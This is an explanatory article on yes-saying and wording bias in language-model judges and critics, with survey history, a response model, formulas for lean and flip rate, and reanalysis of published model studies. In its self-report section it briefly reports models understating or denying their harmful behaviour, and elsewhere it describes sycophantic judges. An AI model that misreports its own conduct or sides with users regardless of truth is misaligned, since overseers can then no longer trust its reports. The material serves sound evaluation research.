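# Acquiescence and wording bias when language models judge and critique answers

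## Yes-saying in surveys and in model judges

Acquiescence, or yes-saying, is the tendency to answer yes or to agree whatever the question says. Survey researchers have studied it in people for decades, because it makes polls overstate support for whatever their statements assert. It matters for language models because companies and researchers now use them to judge whether an answer is right, a reply is safe, or a piece of code does its job. The model often judges by answering a yes-or-no question, and its answer can depend on how the question is worded.

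Suppose a chatbot gives Sydney, rather than Canberra, as the capital of Australia. A second model receives the question and the reply, with the prompt "Is this answer correct?", and answers yes. In a fresh session, with everything else the same, the prompt is "Is this answer incorrect?", and the model answers yes again. The first prompt is the positive form of the question and the second is the reversed form. A yes means opposite things in the two forms, so anyone who ran only one of them would get a verdict that depended on the wording. One contradictory pair does not establish yes-saying, because the model may have answered the reversed form as if it were the positive form, a mistake known as reversal failure. Yes-saying is indicated by a surplus of yeses across the two forms over many pairs, with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. The size and direction of the surplus, in percentage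 points, is the lean. A lean towards no is called no-saying.

A model judge is a language model that returns a verdict or a score on a piece of text. When the judge wrote the text itself, the judgement is a self-evaluation, for example when a model writes a proof and is then asked whether it holds. A critic has to find and describe faults ("the function fails on an empty list"), usually so that a human reviewer or another model can act on them. If a critic tends to say yes when asked whether there is a fault, it will report faults in sound work, and somebody will spend time investigating them. One prompt is often used for thousands of verdicts, so a bias it introduces can affect all of them.

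### What the survey experiments found

The survey researcher Jon Krosnick defined acquiescence in 1999 as the tendency "to endorse any assertion made in a question, regardless of its content", and put the effect at around 10%. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) uses both the definition and the estimate in its tests of models. Under this definition, someone who agrees with ten statements because all ten are true is not acquiescing, so a high rate of yes answers is not enough to show acquiescence. Researchers also have to reverse the statements and check whether the respondent still agrees.

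*The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses* (Kalton and Schuman, 1982) summarises an experiment in which Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser tested for acquiescence with two opposite statements about crime. One was that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime and lawlessness, and the other was the reverse. If only content mattered, the share agreeing with the first would equal the share disagreeing with the second, but 59.6% agreed with the first and 43.2% disagreed with the second. Assuming that everybody picked one of the two options, 56.8% agreed with the second, so each statement had majority agreement. The wording also changed how the answers related to education. Kalton and Schuman add that psychologists of the time mostly thought acquiescence unimportant in psychological tests, though Campbell and colleagues had given reasons in 1960 to doubt that this held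 for social surveys.

The best-known wording experiment in the field shows no-saying, the opposite of yes-saying. In 1941 Donald Rugg reported how Americans answered when asked either whether the United States should allow public speeches against democracy or whether it should forbid them. By the usual account, which *Forbid/Allow Asymmetry in Persuasion* repeats, 75% would not allow the speeches but only 54% would forbid them. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating variation in replicability*, give 62% and 46% for the same experiment. The higher pair probably leaves out people who had no opinion. On the usual figures, 75% said no to "allow" and 46% (100 minus 54) said no to "forbid". These add up to 121%, whereas consistent answers would add up to 100%.

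The result has held up well, with exceptions. Klein and colleagues reran the experiment in 36 samples with 6,344 participants in all, and it replicated. In *Forbid Or Allow?*, an article for CBS News, Frankovic mentions Schuman and Presser's 1970s experiments with the two verbs and a 1989 New Zealand survey. In that survey, 13% agreed that the law should allow speeches promoting racism, and 31% disagreed that it should forbid them. But an American survey the same year about a speech by an admitted communist found practically no difference, with 34% saying they would forbid it and 35% saying they would not allow it.

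This could be a habit of saying no, or the two verbs could differ in meaning. Rugg favoured the second explanation, writing in a passage quoted in Macmillan's *It Depends How You Ask* that the word "forbid" "makes the implied threat to civil liberties more apparent". *The meanings of 'yes' and 'no'*, which reports later experiments, similarly concludes that people with similar attitudes translate them differently into yes and no depending on the verb. Another of Schuman and Presser's experiments added a loaded word without reversing the question. When asked whether an opponent of religion should be "allowed to speak", 65.8% of Americans said yes; with "allowed the freedom to speak", 71.7% did. Silber, Tvinnereim and colleagues (2022), in *Lack of replication or generalization?*, repeated this in eleven countries and found the effect in the five where people value freedom especially highly.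 A general readiness to say yes would not explain that pattern.

*Positive, negative, and bipolar questions* (Kamoen, Holleman and van den Bergh, 2013) reports twelve experiments in which people read a text and rated its quality, a task closer to the work of a model judge. Each reader got positive items ("the text is personal"), negative items ("the text is impersonal"), or a scale running from one adjective to the other. For five of the thirteen adjective pairs, readers disagreed with the negative item more than they agreed with the positive one. For example, they rated a text 0.59 points more personal, on a scale of about seven points, when the item called it impersonal than when the item called it personal. The size of the gap varied a good deal between experiments. Ratings on the two-ended scale largely matched those from the positive items, which suggests that the negative adjectives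 caused the shift, rather than a general tendency to say no. But the earlier studies that the paper reviews, on word pairs other than forbid and allow, mostly found yes-saying. Whether people lean towards yes or no therefore depends on the words in the question.

### Why people say yes

Two of the usual explanations for yes-saying are social. Some respondents agree to be polite to the interviewer, and some defer to the questionnaire because they assume its author knows the subject.

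A third explanation, supported by experimental evidence, is low effort. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert argued that people briefly accept a statement in order to understand it, and that rejecting it is a second step that takes extra effort. If so, people who are tired or overloaded should say yes more often. Hu, Suitner and Navarrete (2024), in *Uncovering the Role of Foreign Language on Acquiescence*, tested this on 413 native Italian speakers, who chose "It's me" or "It's not me" for each of 100 personality traits. Some saw the traits in Italian and some in English, which takes more effort to process. In all three experiments, people took longer to reject a trait than to accept it, and the delay was greater in English. The first experiment found no significant difference between the languages in how often people chose "It's me". In the other two, which excluded English words that the participants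 did not know, the odds of "It's me" were about 15% lower in Italian. Hu and colleagues suspect that unknown words obscured the difference in the first experiment, since people may reject a word they do not understand.

When respondents make very little effort, their careless answers can also be mistaken for a bias. *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias* revisits a series of experiments in which yes-saying appeared to raise the estimated prevalence of some conspiracy beliefs by more than 50%. It shows that inattentive respondents, and "survey trolls" who answer in bad faith, can produce spurious results on low-quality survey platforms.

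Finally, a judge can sometimes answer yes to both a question and its apparent reversal without making an error. A reader can agree that a summary is detailed and also that it leaves things out, because neither phrase has a sharp boundary. Similarly, if an essay has one wrong date, a judge may be right to answer yes to both "Is this essay accurate?", taken to mean "accurate on the whole", and "Does this essay contain an inaccuracy?" Someone therefore has to check that the two answers contradict each other before counting them as an error.

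Each of these explanations needs separate evidence before it can be applied to a language model, because a model can give the same excess of yes answers as a hurried respondent for quite different reasons.

### Reversed items, balanced keying and split ballots

Survey researchers have three standard tools against yes-saying. The simplest is the reversed item, a second statement for which agreement means the opposite of agreement with the first:

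- The text is clear. (Agree or disagree)
- The text is unclear. (Agree or disagree)

Balanced keying extends this to a whole questionnaire, with equal numbers of positive and reversed items. Before adding up, the researcher flips the score on the reversed ones. A short scale for extroversion might contain:

- Positive items: talkative, outgoing
- Reversed items: shy, quiet

Someone who says "It's me" to all four items scores two points out of four, the middle of the scale, instead of looking like a strong extrovert. A uniform tendency to say no cancels in the same way. The 100 traits in the experiments by Hu and colleagues are balanced like this, with half pointing each way within every dimension of personality. The bias cancels only in the total, and each single answer stays as biased as before. Some bias also remains in the total if the items are poorly matched, for example if the reversed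 words attract more noes than the positive words, as some adjectives did in the experiments by Kamoen and colleagues.

In a split ballot the researcher gives different wordings to randomly chosen halves of a sample and compares the results. Rugg's experiment is the classic case:

- First half: Do you think the United States should allow public speeches against democracy?
- Second half: Do you think the United States should forbid public speeches against democracy?

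Because each person sees only one wording, nobody can adjust a second answer to fit the first. But this also means researchers can find contradictions only between groups, not within one person. A tester can check a single model for contradictions without this adjustment by giving it each wording in a separate session, with no record of the other.

Researchers also use split ballots to test other fixes. In 1974, the US General Social Survey used one to compare an agree-or-disagree item about women in politics with a version that asked respondents to choose between two positions. The wording affected the answers, and *Replication of Two GSS Question Form Effect Experiments* (1988) reports that the effect generally replicated in 1982.

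Kalton and Schuman point out that a split ballot cannot show which wording is better. It measures consistency, and an opinion usually has no true value to check against. Some questions put to model judges do have a checkable answer, such as whether Sydney is the capital of Australia. For these, a tester can find out which form of the question yields more correct verdicts. The limitation still applies to questions like "Is this poem moving?"

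### Four biases that resemble yes-saying

*Sycophancy* is yielding to a view that the user has stated. If the user writes "I'm fairly sure Sydney is right", a sycophantic judge will answer yes to "Is this correct?" and no to "Is this incorrect?", because both answers side with the user. A yes-saying judge will answer yes to both questions, even if the user has stated no view. Leading questions make the two biases hard to tell apart. Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues tested nine models for acquiescence in *Do LLMs Exhibit Human-like Response Biases?* by turning ordinary survey questions into ones such as "Wouldn't you agree that the United States is more united now...?" *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* objects that a yes to a negative question like this does not always mean agreement. The phrase "Wouldn't you agree" also hints at what the asker believes, so a rise in yeses could equally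 be sycophancy.

*Leniency* is a real tendency to accept too many answers. Suppose a lenient judge and a yes-saying judge grade the same 100 wrong answers. Asked whether each answer is correct, both say yes to 30, so this question alone can't distinguish them. Asked whether each answer is incorrect, the lenient judge says no to the same 30, while the yes-saying judge says no to only five. Reversing the question therefore reveals yes-saying but not leniency, because the lenient judge's verdicts are consistent even when they are wrong. Detecting leniency requires a set of answers whose correctness is already known.

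A judge shows *position bias* when its verdict depends on where something appears in the prompt. For example, a judge that compares two answers may favour whichever comes first. If a prompt always offers "yes or no" in that order, a preference for the first option can look like yes-saying. Swapping the options distinguishes position bias from yes-saying. Kalton and Schuman report that people also have a slight tendency to favour the first alternative on a written list.

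A judge with *self-preference* rates its own text above text of equal quality from another source, whatever the form of the question. In self-evaluation, this bias is easy to mistake for yes-saying, because both push the judge towards yes when the question is "Is your answer correct?" When the question is "Is your answer wrong?", self-preference pushes it towards no, while yes-saying still pushes it towards yes.

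## Separating yes-saying from real judgement

A language model judge may say yes partly because of its view of the answer and partly because it tends to say yes. Comparing its responses to two opposite wordings of a question shows how much each contributes, under assumptions that psychologists express as an equation. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, applied such an equation to 56 language models and to large samples of people. They found that the models' scores on personality questionnaires differed mostly because of this tendency, whereas people's scores differed mostly because of their personalities.

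### A model of a biased answer

The equation describes one respondent's answer, x, to one item on a rating scale:

x = m + k(θ − m) + b + ε

Here m is the midpoint of the scale (3 on a scale from 1 to 5), and θ (theta) is the respondent's real position on whatever the items measure. The key, k, is +1 for a positive item and −1 for a reversed one, so the same real position moves the answers to the two items in opposite directions. The bias, b, is above zero for a yes-sayer and below zero for a no-sayer, and it shifts every answer in the same direction. The last term, ε (epsilon), is random noise.

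Suppose an anxious person has a θ of 4 and a b of 0.5. Ignoring noise, their answer to "I worry about things" is 3 + 1 + 0.5 = 4.5, and their answer to the reversed item "I keep my cool" is 3 − 1 + 0.5 = 2.5. The researcher sees only these two answers and wants to recover θ and b from them.

Averaging over many items of each kind removes most of the noise and leaves two equations:

- mean positive answer = θ + b
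- mean reversed answer = 2m − θ + b

Adding the two equations cancels θ and leaves 2m + 2b, so half the sum minus the midpoint m gives the bias b: (4.5 + 2.5)/2 − 3 = 0.5. Subtracting the second equation from the first cancels b and leaves 2θ − 2m, so half the difference plus the midpoint gives the real position θ: (4.5 − 2.5)/2 + 3 = 4. For a model judge, b is its lean toward saying yes and θ is its real judgement.

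The calculation assumes the pull is equally strong on both kinds of item. *Measuring single constructs by single items*, a paper on short personality questionnaires, calls this assumption improbable, especially because reversed items often contain a negation. If the pull in the example were 0.8 on the positive item and 0.2 on the reversed one, the answers would be 4.8 and 2.2. The half-sum would still give the average pull of 0.5, but the half-difference would put the person at 4.3 instead of 4. The calculation also assumes the respondent notices the reversal, which some model judges fail to do.

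### Counting contradictory pairs

For yes-or-no questions, count yes as 1 and no as 0, which makes the midpoint one half. Suppose a judge sees each of N answers twice, in separate sessions, once with "Is it correct?" and once with "Is it incorrect?" If it says yes and then no, it has accepted the answer, and if it says no and then yes, it has rejected it. In both cases the half-sum is one half, so the pair adds nothing to the lean. A yes-yes pair has a half-sum of 1, which is one half above the midpoint, and a no-no pair has a half-sum of 0, which is one half below it. Averaging over all the pairs gives the lean, and counting the contradictions in either direction gives the flip rate:

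- lean = (yes-yes pairs − no-no pairs) / 2N
- flip rate = (yes-yes pairs + no-no pairs) / N

Contradictions in opposite directions cancel out in the lean but not in the flip rate. A judge with 30 yes-yes pairs and 30 no-no pairs out of 100 has a lean of zero and a flip rate of 60%. The lean can be at most half the flip rate in either direction, so it ranges from 50 points towards no to 50 points towards yes. A tester can calculate the lean from the percentage of yeses under each form, by adding the two percentages, subtracting 100 and halving the result. To calculate the flip rate, the tester needs both verdicts on each answer.

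Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, provide real counts to put into these formulas. They took 160 texts to which exactly one of three labels applied, and asked of each label "Is it true that the label is X?" and "Is it true that the label is not X?", which made 480 pairs. One system was Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability of yes instead of text. The other was Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight language model, whose probabilities they obtained in two ways: from the chance that its reply would begin with yes, and from a number that it wrote out. Counting a probability above one half as a yes gives these results:

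| System | Yes-yes pairs | No-no pairs | Lean (points) | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 31 | 1 | +3.1 | 6.7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, first word of reply | 4 | 196 | −20.0 | 41.7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, written probability | 47 | 10 | +3.9 | 11.9% |

The same Qwen model leans strongly towards answering no under one method and slightly towards answering yes under the other. The lean therefore depends on the method as well as the model, so a figure from one method may not hold for another.

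Papers also differ in the formulas they use. *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (Huang, Lu and Cai, 2026) first recodes the answers so that both forms count towards the same proposition. This swaps the two roles, so the half-sum becomes the judgement and the half-difference becomes the lean, which averaged 11 points towards no across the eight models tested. An earlier paper, *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026), reports the whole difference, which is twice the lean as defined here. Anyone who takes the difference without recoding the answers will mistake part of the judgement for bias.

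### Three judges with the same score

Suppose three judges grade the same 200 answers, of which 100 are right and 100 are wrong. Asked "Is it correct?", each of them says yes to 80 of the right answers and 40 of the wrong ones. Each has given 140 correct verdicts (80 acceptances and 60 rejections), an accuracy of 70%. Their counts are identical, so no statistic based on these totals can tell them apart. Their answers to "Is it incorrect?" are different:

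| | Yes-sayer | Lenient judge | Judge with reversal failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Is it correct?": yes to right answers | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| "Is it correct?": yes to wrong answers | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| "Is it incorrect?": yes to right answers | 40 | 20 | 80 |
| "Is it incorrect?": yes to wrong answers | 80 | 60 | 40 |
| Lean (points) | +10 | 0 | +10 |
| Accuracy on "Is it incorrect?" | 70% | 70% | 30% |

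All three judges answer yes to 60% of the positive questions. The yes-sayer also answers yes to 60% of the reversed ones, so its lean is (60 + 60 − 100)/2, or 10 points. The lenient judge answers yes to only 40% of the reversed questions, so its lean is zero, although it accepts 40 wrong answers.

The judge with reversal failure ignores the reversal. It says yes to 60% of the reversed questions, as the yes-sayer does, so it has the same lean. A tester who knows which answers are right can tell the two apart by their accuracy on the reversed form. The yes-sayer correctly says yes to 80 wrong answers and no to 60 right ones, for an accuracy of 70%. The judge with reversal failure correctly says yes to only 40 wrong answers and no to only 20 right ones, for an accuracy of 30%, well below the 50% expected from guessing at random.

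Without labels, the tester can compare the two verdicts on each answer. The judge with reversal failure gives the same word both times, producing 120 yes-yes pairs, 80 no-no pairs and a flip rate of 100%. The yes-sayer's totals allow any flip rate from 20% to 60%, depending on which answers received its extra yeses. This check is useful for the Qwen counts because a model that ignored the word "not" would have produced a yes-yes pair for every statement it accepted, and Qwen's first-word method produced only four. Li and colleagues found the same reluctance to say yes when they replaced "not X" with "either Y or Z", which contains no negation.

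The response model explains why reversal failure looks like a lean. If the judge treats every question as positive, k stays at +1 and both means equal θ + b. The half-difference is then zero, as if the judge had no opinion, and the half-sum is θ + b, so the judge's real opinion is counted as bias. In the example, the judge has a 10-point lean because it accepts 60% of the answers, 10 points more than half. If it had accepted exactly half, its lean would have been zero, and only the flip rate or the labels would have revealed the problem.

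Averaging the verdicts from the two forms corrects only yes-saying. It lowers the yes-sayer's acceptance of right answers from 80% to 70% and of wrong answers from 40% to 30%, which removes the lean toward yes. The lenient judge stays at 80% and 40%. For the judge with reversal failure, both figures become 50%, so the averaged verdicts no longer distinguish right answers from wrong ones, even though its answers to the positive form did.

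Signal detection theory, a way of analysing decisions under uncertainty, separates the three judges with two numbers. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) uses them to study when models act. If H is the share of yeses when yes is the right answer, and F is the share of yeses when no is the right answer, then:

- sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- criterion: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. Sensitivity measures how well the judge tells the two cases apart, and a criterion above zero means the judge is biased toward no. On "Is it correct?", all three judges have a sensitivity of 1.09 and a criterion of −0.29. On "Is it incorrect?", the yes-sayer has the same two values because it is still biased toward yes. The lenient judge has the same sensitivity, but its criterion rises to +0.29 because it is biased against calling answers incorrect.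 The judge with reversal failure keeps its criterion of −0.29, but its sensitivity falls to −1.09.

Human respondents pose the same problem. Nieto, Garrido and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Wording Effects Does Not Help in Recovering Uncontaminated Person Scores*, describe a person whose true score is 36 out of 40 on a balanced ten-item questionnaire. The score drops to 25 if the person answers the reversed items as though they were positive, and to 26 if the person agrees too often. Nieto and colleagues simulated respondents with known true scores and fitted a model that gave each respondent a bias term, much like b. The term made the model fit the data far better, but it brought the estimated scores no closer to the true ones. For respondents who had answered reversed items carelessly, the estimated bias could reflect their real score, as it does for the judge with reversal failure.

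A model may still have a judgement when its verdict is unreliable. In *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) could still read models' judgements from their internal activations when reversing the question had made the verdicts unreliable.

### What the lean can still hide

Reversing the question separates a model's lean towards one answer from its judgement, but the lean can have several causes. In a prompt that ends "Answer yes or no", the affirmative verdict is always expressed by the word "yes" and always listed first. Huang separated these three factors in an experiment in which ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google judged moral dilemmas.

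Huang first asked each question with the options in both orders to isolate position bias. The remaining bias came from the answer word or the verdict. On Huang's scale, which runs from −1 to +1 and gives scores equal to twice the lean, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning scored −0.91. A preference for the option printed last accounted for −0.21 of this, and −0.70 remained after balancing the order.

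Huang then replaced "yes" and "no" with the letters A and B, and varied which letter stood for the affirmative verdict. This exposed a bias that reversing the question had missed. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna had scored −0.08 with yes and no, which was not distinguishable from zero, but with letters it favoured the affirmative verdict by 0.42. The model may have a bias towards affirming and another against the word "yes", which cancel out when the prompt asks for a yes or a no. A score near zero in one format therefore does not guarantee that the model will be unbiased in another.

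In Huang's data, the two forms disagreed most on dilemmas where the model was close to undecided, and hardly at all where it strongly favoured one answer. A tester who uses only answers that are easy to judge could therefore find almost no bias in a judge that is heavily biased on difficult ones.

### Models compared with people

Meyer and colleagues studied why models get different scores on psychological tests, rather than testing a single judge. They gave a 300-item personality questionnaire to 46 open-weight and 10 proprietary models, all trained to follow instructions. The models answered each item on a five-point scale in a fresh chat. The questionnaire measures five traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism), and between 40% and 60% of the items for each trait are reversed. Meyer and colleagues compared the models with 20,993 people who had answered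 the same items.

Their test correlates respondents' mean answers to positive items with their mean answers to reversed items. If respondents differ mainly in anxiety, those who agree strongly with "I worry about things" will disagree with "I keep my cool", so the correlation will be negative. If they differ mainly in bias, yes-sayers will score high on both kinds of item and no-sayers low on both, so the correlation will be positive.

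The response model turns this correlation into a percentage. Write V(b) for the variance of the bias across respondents and V(θ) for the variance of the trait, and assume that the two are independent. The bias enters both means with the same sign and the trait enters them with opposite signs, so their covariance is V(b) − V(θ). Noise aside, each mean has a variance of V(b) + V(θ). The correlation, ρ (rho), is the first expression divided by the second, and rearranging it gives:

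share of variation due to bias = V(b) / [V(b) + V(θ)] = (1 + ρ) / 2

A correlation of −1 means that bias explains none of the variation, and a correlation of +1 means that it explains all of it.

The correlations ranged from −0.69 (agreeableness) to −0.82 (neuroticism) for people, and from +0.61 (agreeableness) to +0.81 (extraversion) for models. By the formula, bias therefore accounts for 9–16% of the variation between people and 81–90% of the variation between models. Five of the models gave the same number for every item. Without them, the models' correlations were somewhat weaker, ranging from +0.55 to +0.74 across the five traits.

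Some of what the formula counts as bias could in principle be reversal failure, because a panel of models that ignored every reversal would also produce a positive correlation. Meyer and colleagues checked for one version of this problem by leaving out the reversed items that contained a negation, which changed the correlations by at most 0.08. The fresh chats also help, because a model that sees "I keep my cool" has no earlier items from which to guess that the questionnaire is about anxiety. These checks make reversal failure an unlikely explanation for most of the result, though they do not test whether each model understood each item.

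Some models leaned towards the top of the scale and others towards the bottom, so the bias was not a general tendency to agree. Meyer and colleagues take this as evidence against sycophancy, which they would expect to push every model the same way. They do not identify what causes the bias.

Larger models were only slightly less biased. Across the open-weight models, which had 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, the correlation between the size of the bias and the logarithm of the parameter count was between −0.14 and −0.25, and it was not statistically significant for any trait. The proprietary models, tested in April and May 2026, were significantly less biased than the open-weight models for agreeableness and neuroticism. Their bias matched the median person's for agreeableness and conscientiousness, and was about twice the median person's for openness and extraversion. Meyer and colleagues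 treat these comparisons as descriptive because they tested only ten proprietary models.

### Why biased answers can look reliable

Psychologists usually check a questionnaire by testing whether its items correlate with one another. A common measure is Cronbach's alpha, which approaches 1 when respondents who score high on one item also score high on the others. This check can fail badly if all the items are positively worded, because a yes-sayer then scores high on every item and a no-sayer scores low. The items therefore correlate even if the respondents do not differ in the trait being measured.

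Meyer and colleagues call the missing safeguard *response orthogonality*, the proportion of items on which the trait and the bias push the answer in opposite directions. For questionnaires, they measured it by the share of reversed items, and they extended the idea to other tasks. In a choice between lotteries, for example, the riskier option should sometimes be A and sometimes B. If it is always B, a model that tends to answer B regardless of content will look like a risk-taker.

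They tested the idea on 29 scales and tasks: the five personality scales and 24 measures of risk preference, for which 1,507 people provided the human comparison. For the models, the correlation between the share of reversed items and the average agreement between items was −0.95. On scales with few or no reversed items, alpha was between 0.85 and 0.96, which researchers would normally consider excellent. On balanced scales the agreement fell to about zero, and on one task alpha was −0.52. For people the correlation was only −0.41, and their answers still agreed with one another on balanced scales. The pattern for models held under all ten prompting methods they tried, including reversing the order of the options.

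A grading rubric on which yes always earns a point has the same weakness as a questionnaire whose items are all worded positively. If a judge gives the same answer to ten such criteria, the reason may be the quality of the text or the judge's tendency to favor one answer.

### Variation between models and the error of one model

The 81–90% figure describes differences between models. It does not measure how large any model's bias is or what share of a model's answers bias determines.

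The size of a bias doesn't determine how much of the variation between models it explains. If every model leaned towards yes by exactly one point on the five-point scale, the bias would distort every answer but explain none of the variation, because it would be the same for every model. A much smaller bias can explain most of the variation if it differs between models. For example, if the models' real positions have a standard deviation of 0.1 points and their biases one of 0.2 points, the variances are 0.01 and 0.04, so bias explains 80% of the variation even though a typical bias is only a fifth of a point. The second case is relevant here because the estimated traits of the 56 models clustered near the midpoint.

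Meyer and colleagues measured the size of the bias separately, over the 14 scales and tasks that allowed it. It averaged 0.48 for open-weight models and 0.23 for proprietary ones, with individual models ranging from 0.15 to 0.99. The figure for the average person was 0.09, but that comes from averaging many people's answers, which partly cancels their individual biases. The models' bias also depended on the subject, and was larger on the risk measures (0.51) than on the personality scales (0.30).

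None of these figures can be used to estimate the bias of a judge that checks facts or code. A language model has very little basis for answering a questionnaire item like "I keep my cool", whereas a question about the capital of Australia has a definite answer that the model probably knows. Huang found the largest biases where models were close to undecided, so questionnaires may well produce more bias than factual questions do.

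Other experiments show that models also differ in their actual judgements. Kriegmair and Wulff's *Machine individuality* (2026) collected 74.9 million ratings from ten open-weight models, which scored more than 100,000 words for qualities such as concreteness and morality. The analysis separated each model's general tendency to rate high or low from its responses to individual words. These word-specific responses accounted for 16.9% of the variation in the ratings on average, and a model's responses on one quality helped to predict its responses on the others. Huang and colleagues compared models' moral judgements across six languages, after averaging over opposite wordings and removing what the models had in common. In 39 of 48 cases, a model's judgements in one language most closely matched the same model's judgements in another language, against about 5 expected by chance.

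### What models say about themselves

A developer might ask a model whether it is cautious, or whether it would ever mislead a user, and treat the answer as information about the model. Evidence from Meyer and colleagues suggests that if all such questions are worded positively, one model could look more cautious than another merely because it says yes more often. Choosing different questions could reverse the ranking. Testers should at least ask each question in both positive and negative form and report any lean toward yes or no alongside the score.

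*Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) is more favourable to these questionnaires. It found that the answers contain stable information about each model across repeated tests, although the results vary with the language and the response format. But stable answers may still reflect bias, because Meyer and colleagues found that a model's bias kept much the same direction and size within a given type of questionnaire.

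A more direct test is to compare what models report with what they do, and the two match poorly. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), direct self-reports correlated at only 0.04 with the models' behaviour. Asking a model which of two situations was more likely to produce the behaviour worked better, with a correlation of 0.22. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) compared 25 models on scenarios derived from the questionnaire statements and also found that self-reports predicted behaviour poorly. It cautions that some mismatches are legitimate. A model may truthfully report that it usually recommends considering the other person's perspective, and still advise against it when that person's view is harmful. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found a gap using a questionnaire designed for language models,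 so the problem is not confined to questionnaires written for people.

Yes-saying cannot account for all of this gap. The models in *Strangers to Themselves* understated their harmful behaviour, and on some tests they denied it almost every time. A model that answers no to "Do you flatter users?" and yes to "Do you avoid flattering users?" has a lean of zero but may still flatter users.

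## Which way models lean on yes-or-no questions

In 2024, Tjuatja and colleagues published the first test of language models specifically for yes-saying. They tested nine models that are now several generations old: six from Meta's Llama 2 series, an adaptation of Llama 2 called Solar, and two versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5. They took 176 survey questions that offered a choice and rewrote each as a yes-or-no question, beginning "Wouldn't you agree" or similar, in which yes meant choosing the original first option. They sampled 50 answers to each wording. A model that behaved like people would say yes to the new question more often than it had chosen the first option in the old one.

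The models showed no consistent human-like pattern. The base Llama 2 models reacted to the new wording more than the chat versions, which Meta had trained further on human feedback. All nine models also changed their answers significantly when Tjuatja and colleagues added typing errors or scrambled letters, which people easily read past. A shift after rewording therefore may not reflect a tendency to agree.

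Later experiments support the objection that a yes to a "Wouldn't you agree" question is ambiguous. Daniel Braun, who raised the objection in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, later asked five newer models both "Do you agree" and "Don't you agree" about the same English texts. All five said yes more often to the negative version, by 4 to 8 percentage points. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) found a far larger effect in one model in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, which compared questions such as "Is it incorrect that...?" with "Is it not correct that...?" Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 said yes to 23.5% of the first kind and 84.5% of the second, although the right answers were the same. People often use the second kind to invite agreement, so a yes may mean "yes, it is correct".

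### A reported lean towards no

Braun's main experiment used a simpler reversal. The five models were Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B from Meta, Mistral-Small-24B from the French company Mistral, Google's Gemma-2-27B, and GPT-4o from OpenAI. They answered questions about legal texts in nine tasks, seven in English, one in German and one in Polish. Some tasks needed legal knowledge, such as recognising hearsay, and others were closer to reading comprehension, such as deciding whether a sentence defines a term. Each text came with five wordings, in separate requests that asked for a one-word reply:

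- Neutral: What kind of clause is this? ("Valid" or "Void")
- Yes or no: Is this clause valid?
- Agree: Do you agree that this clause is valid?
- Negated agree: Don't you agree that this clause is valid?
- Disagree: Do you disagree that this clause is valid?

Braun used the neutral wording as the baseline. Its options A and B correspond to yes and no in the second and third wordings. In English, noes outnumbered the baseline's B answers by 31% to 203% on the plain yes-or-no question and by 29% to 187% on the "agree" question, depending on the model. For four of the five models, noes to the "disagree" question outnumbered them too. Since a no to the "agree" question means the opposite of a no to the "disagree" question, Braun concluded that the models favour the word "no" itself. German and Polish showed no clear pattern.

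The conclusion depends on a mismatched comparison. Someone who says no to "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" thinks the clause is valid, which is option A. Braun labels the answer correctly in the table but compares its count with the count for option B. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, answered no to the "disagree" question 1,390 times and had chosen B 479 times, which gives the reported increase of 190%. But it had chosen A 2,915 times, so the correct comparison shows a decrease of 52%. The other four models also show decreases, of 31% to 85%.

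The neutral wording is also a doubtful baseline for the other comparisons, because it always listed option A first. One task asked whether a contract clause capped a party's liability, and half of the 1,246 clauses did. With the neutral wording, four of the five models answered "Cap" for at least 1,178 of them. When the question became "Does the clause specify a cap on liability...?", the same four said yes to between 214 and 698, and their accuracy rose. Much of the increase in noes on this task was therefore a correction of excess "Cap" answers. That excess might reflect a preference for the first option or something in the neutral question, but it isn't evidence that the models lean towards "no".

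### What the published counts show

The formula for the lean needs no neutral baseline, because it compares a question with its reversal. In English, each model answered 3,394 "agree" questions and the same number of "disagree" questions. Llama-3.1-8B said yes to 2,279 of the first and 2,004 of the second. If its answers had been consistent, the yeses would have added up to 3,394, so there were 889 too many:

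lean = (2,279 + 2,004 − 3,394) / (2 × 3,394) = 13.1 points towards yes

Braun does not report the other leans below, which come from applying the same arithmetic to Braun's published counts. The last two columns show how often the answers were right, calculated from the published results for each English task.

| Model | Lean, English | Lean, German | Lean, Polish | Accuracy on "agree", English | Accuracy on "disagree", English |
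|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +13.1 | −2.0 | +13.6 | 74% | 51% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | +10.0 | −7.3 | +8.5 | 80% | 51% |
| Gemma-2-27B | +14.0 | +8.1 | +3.5 | 72% | 63% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +15.0 | +17.0 | +31.0 | 81% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | −0.9 | −0.1 | +15.8 | 82% | 72% |

On this measure, four of the five models lean towards yes in English, and GPT-4o has almost no lean. All five lean towards yes in Polish, while the German results are mixed. German and Polish were each tested with only one task, so the differences could come from the task as easily as from the language.

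The calculation assumes that "yes" in the table means the model replied yes. Braun's text makes this less certain, because it says that answers to the "disagree" question were inverted before scoring, but the per-task results fit uninverted answers much better. On a task about confidential information, GPT-4o's published accuracy is 93% for "agree" and 7% for "disagree". A competent judge would get these scores if a yes to either question were counted as the same verdict.

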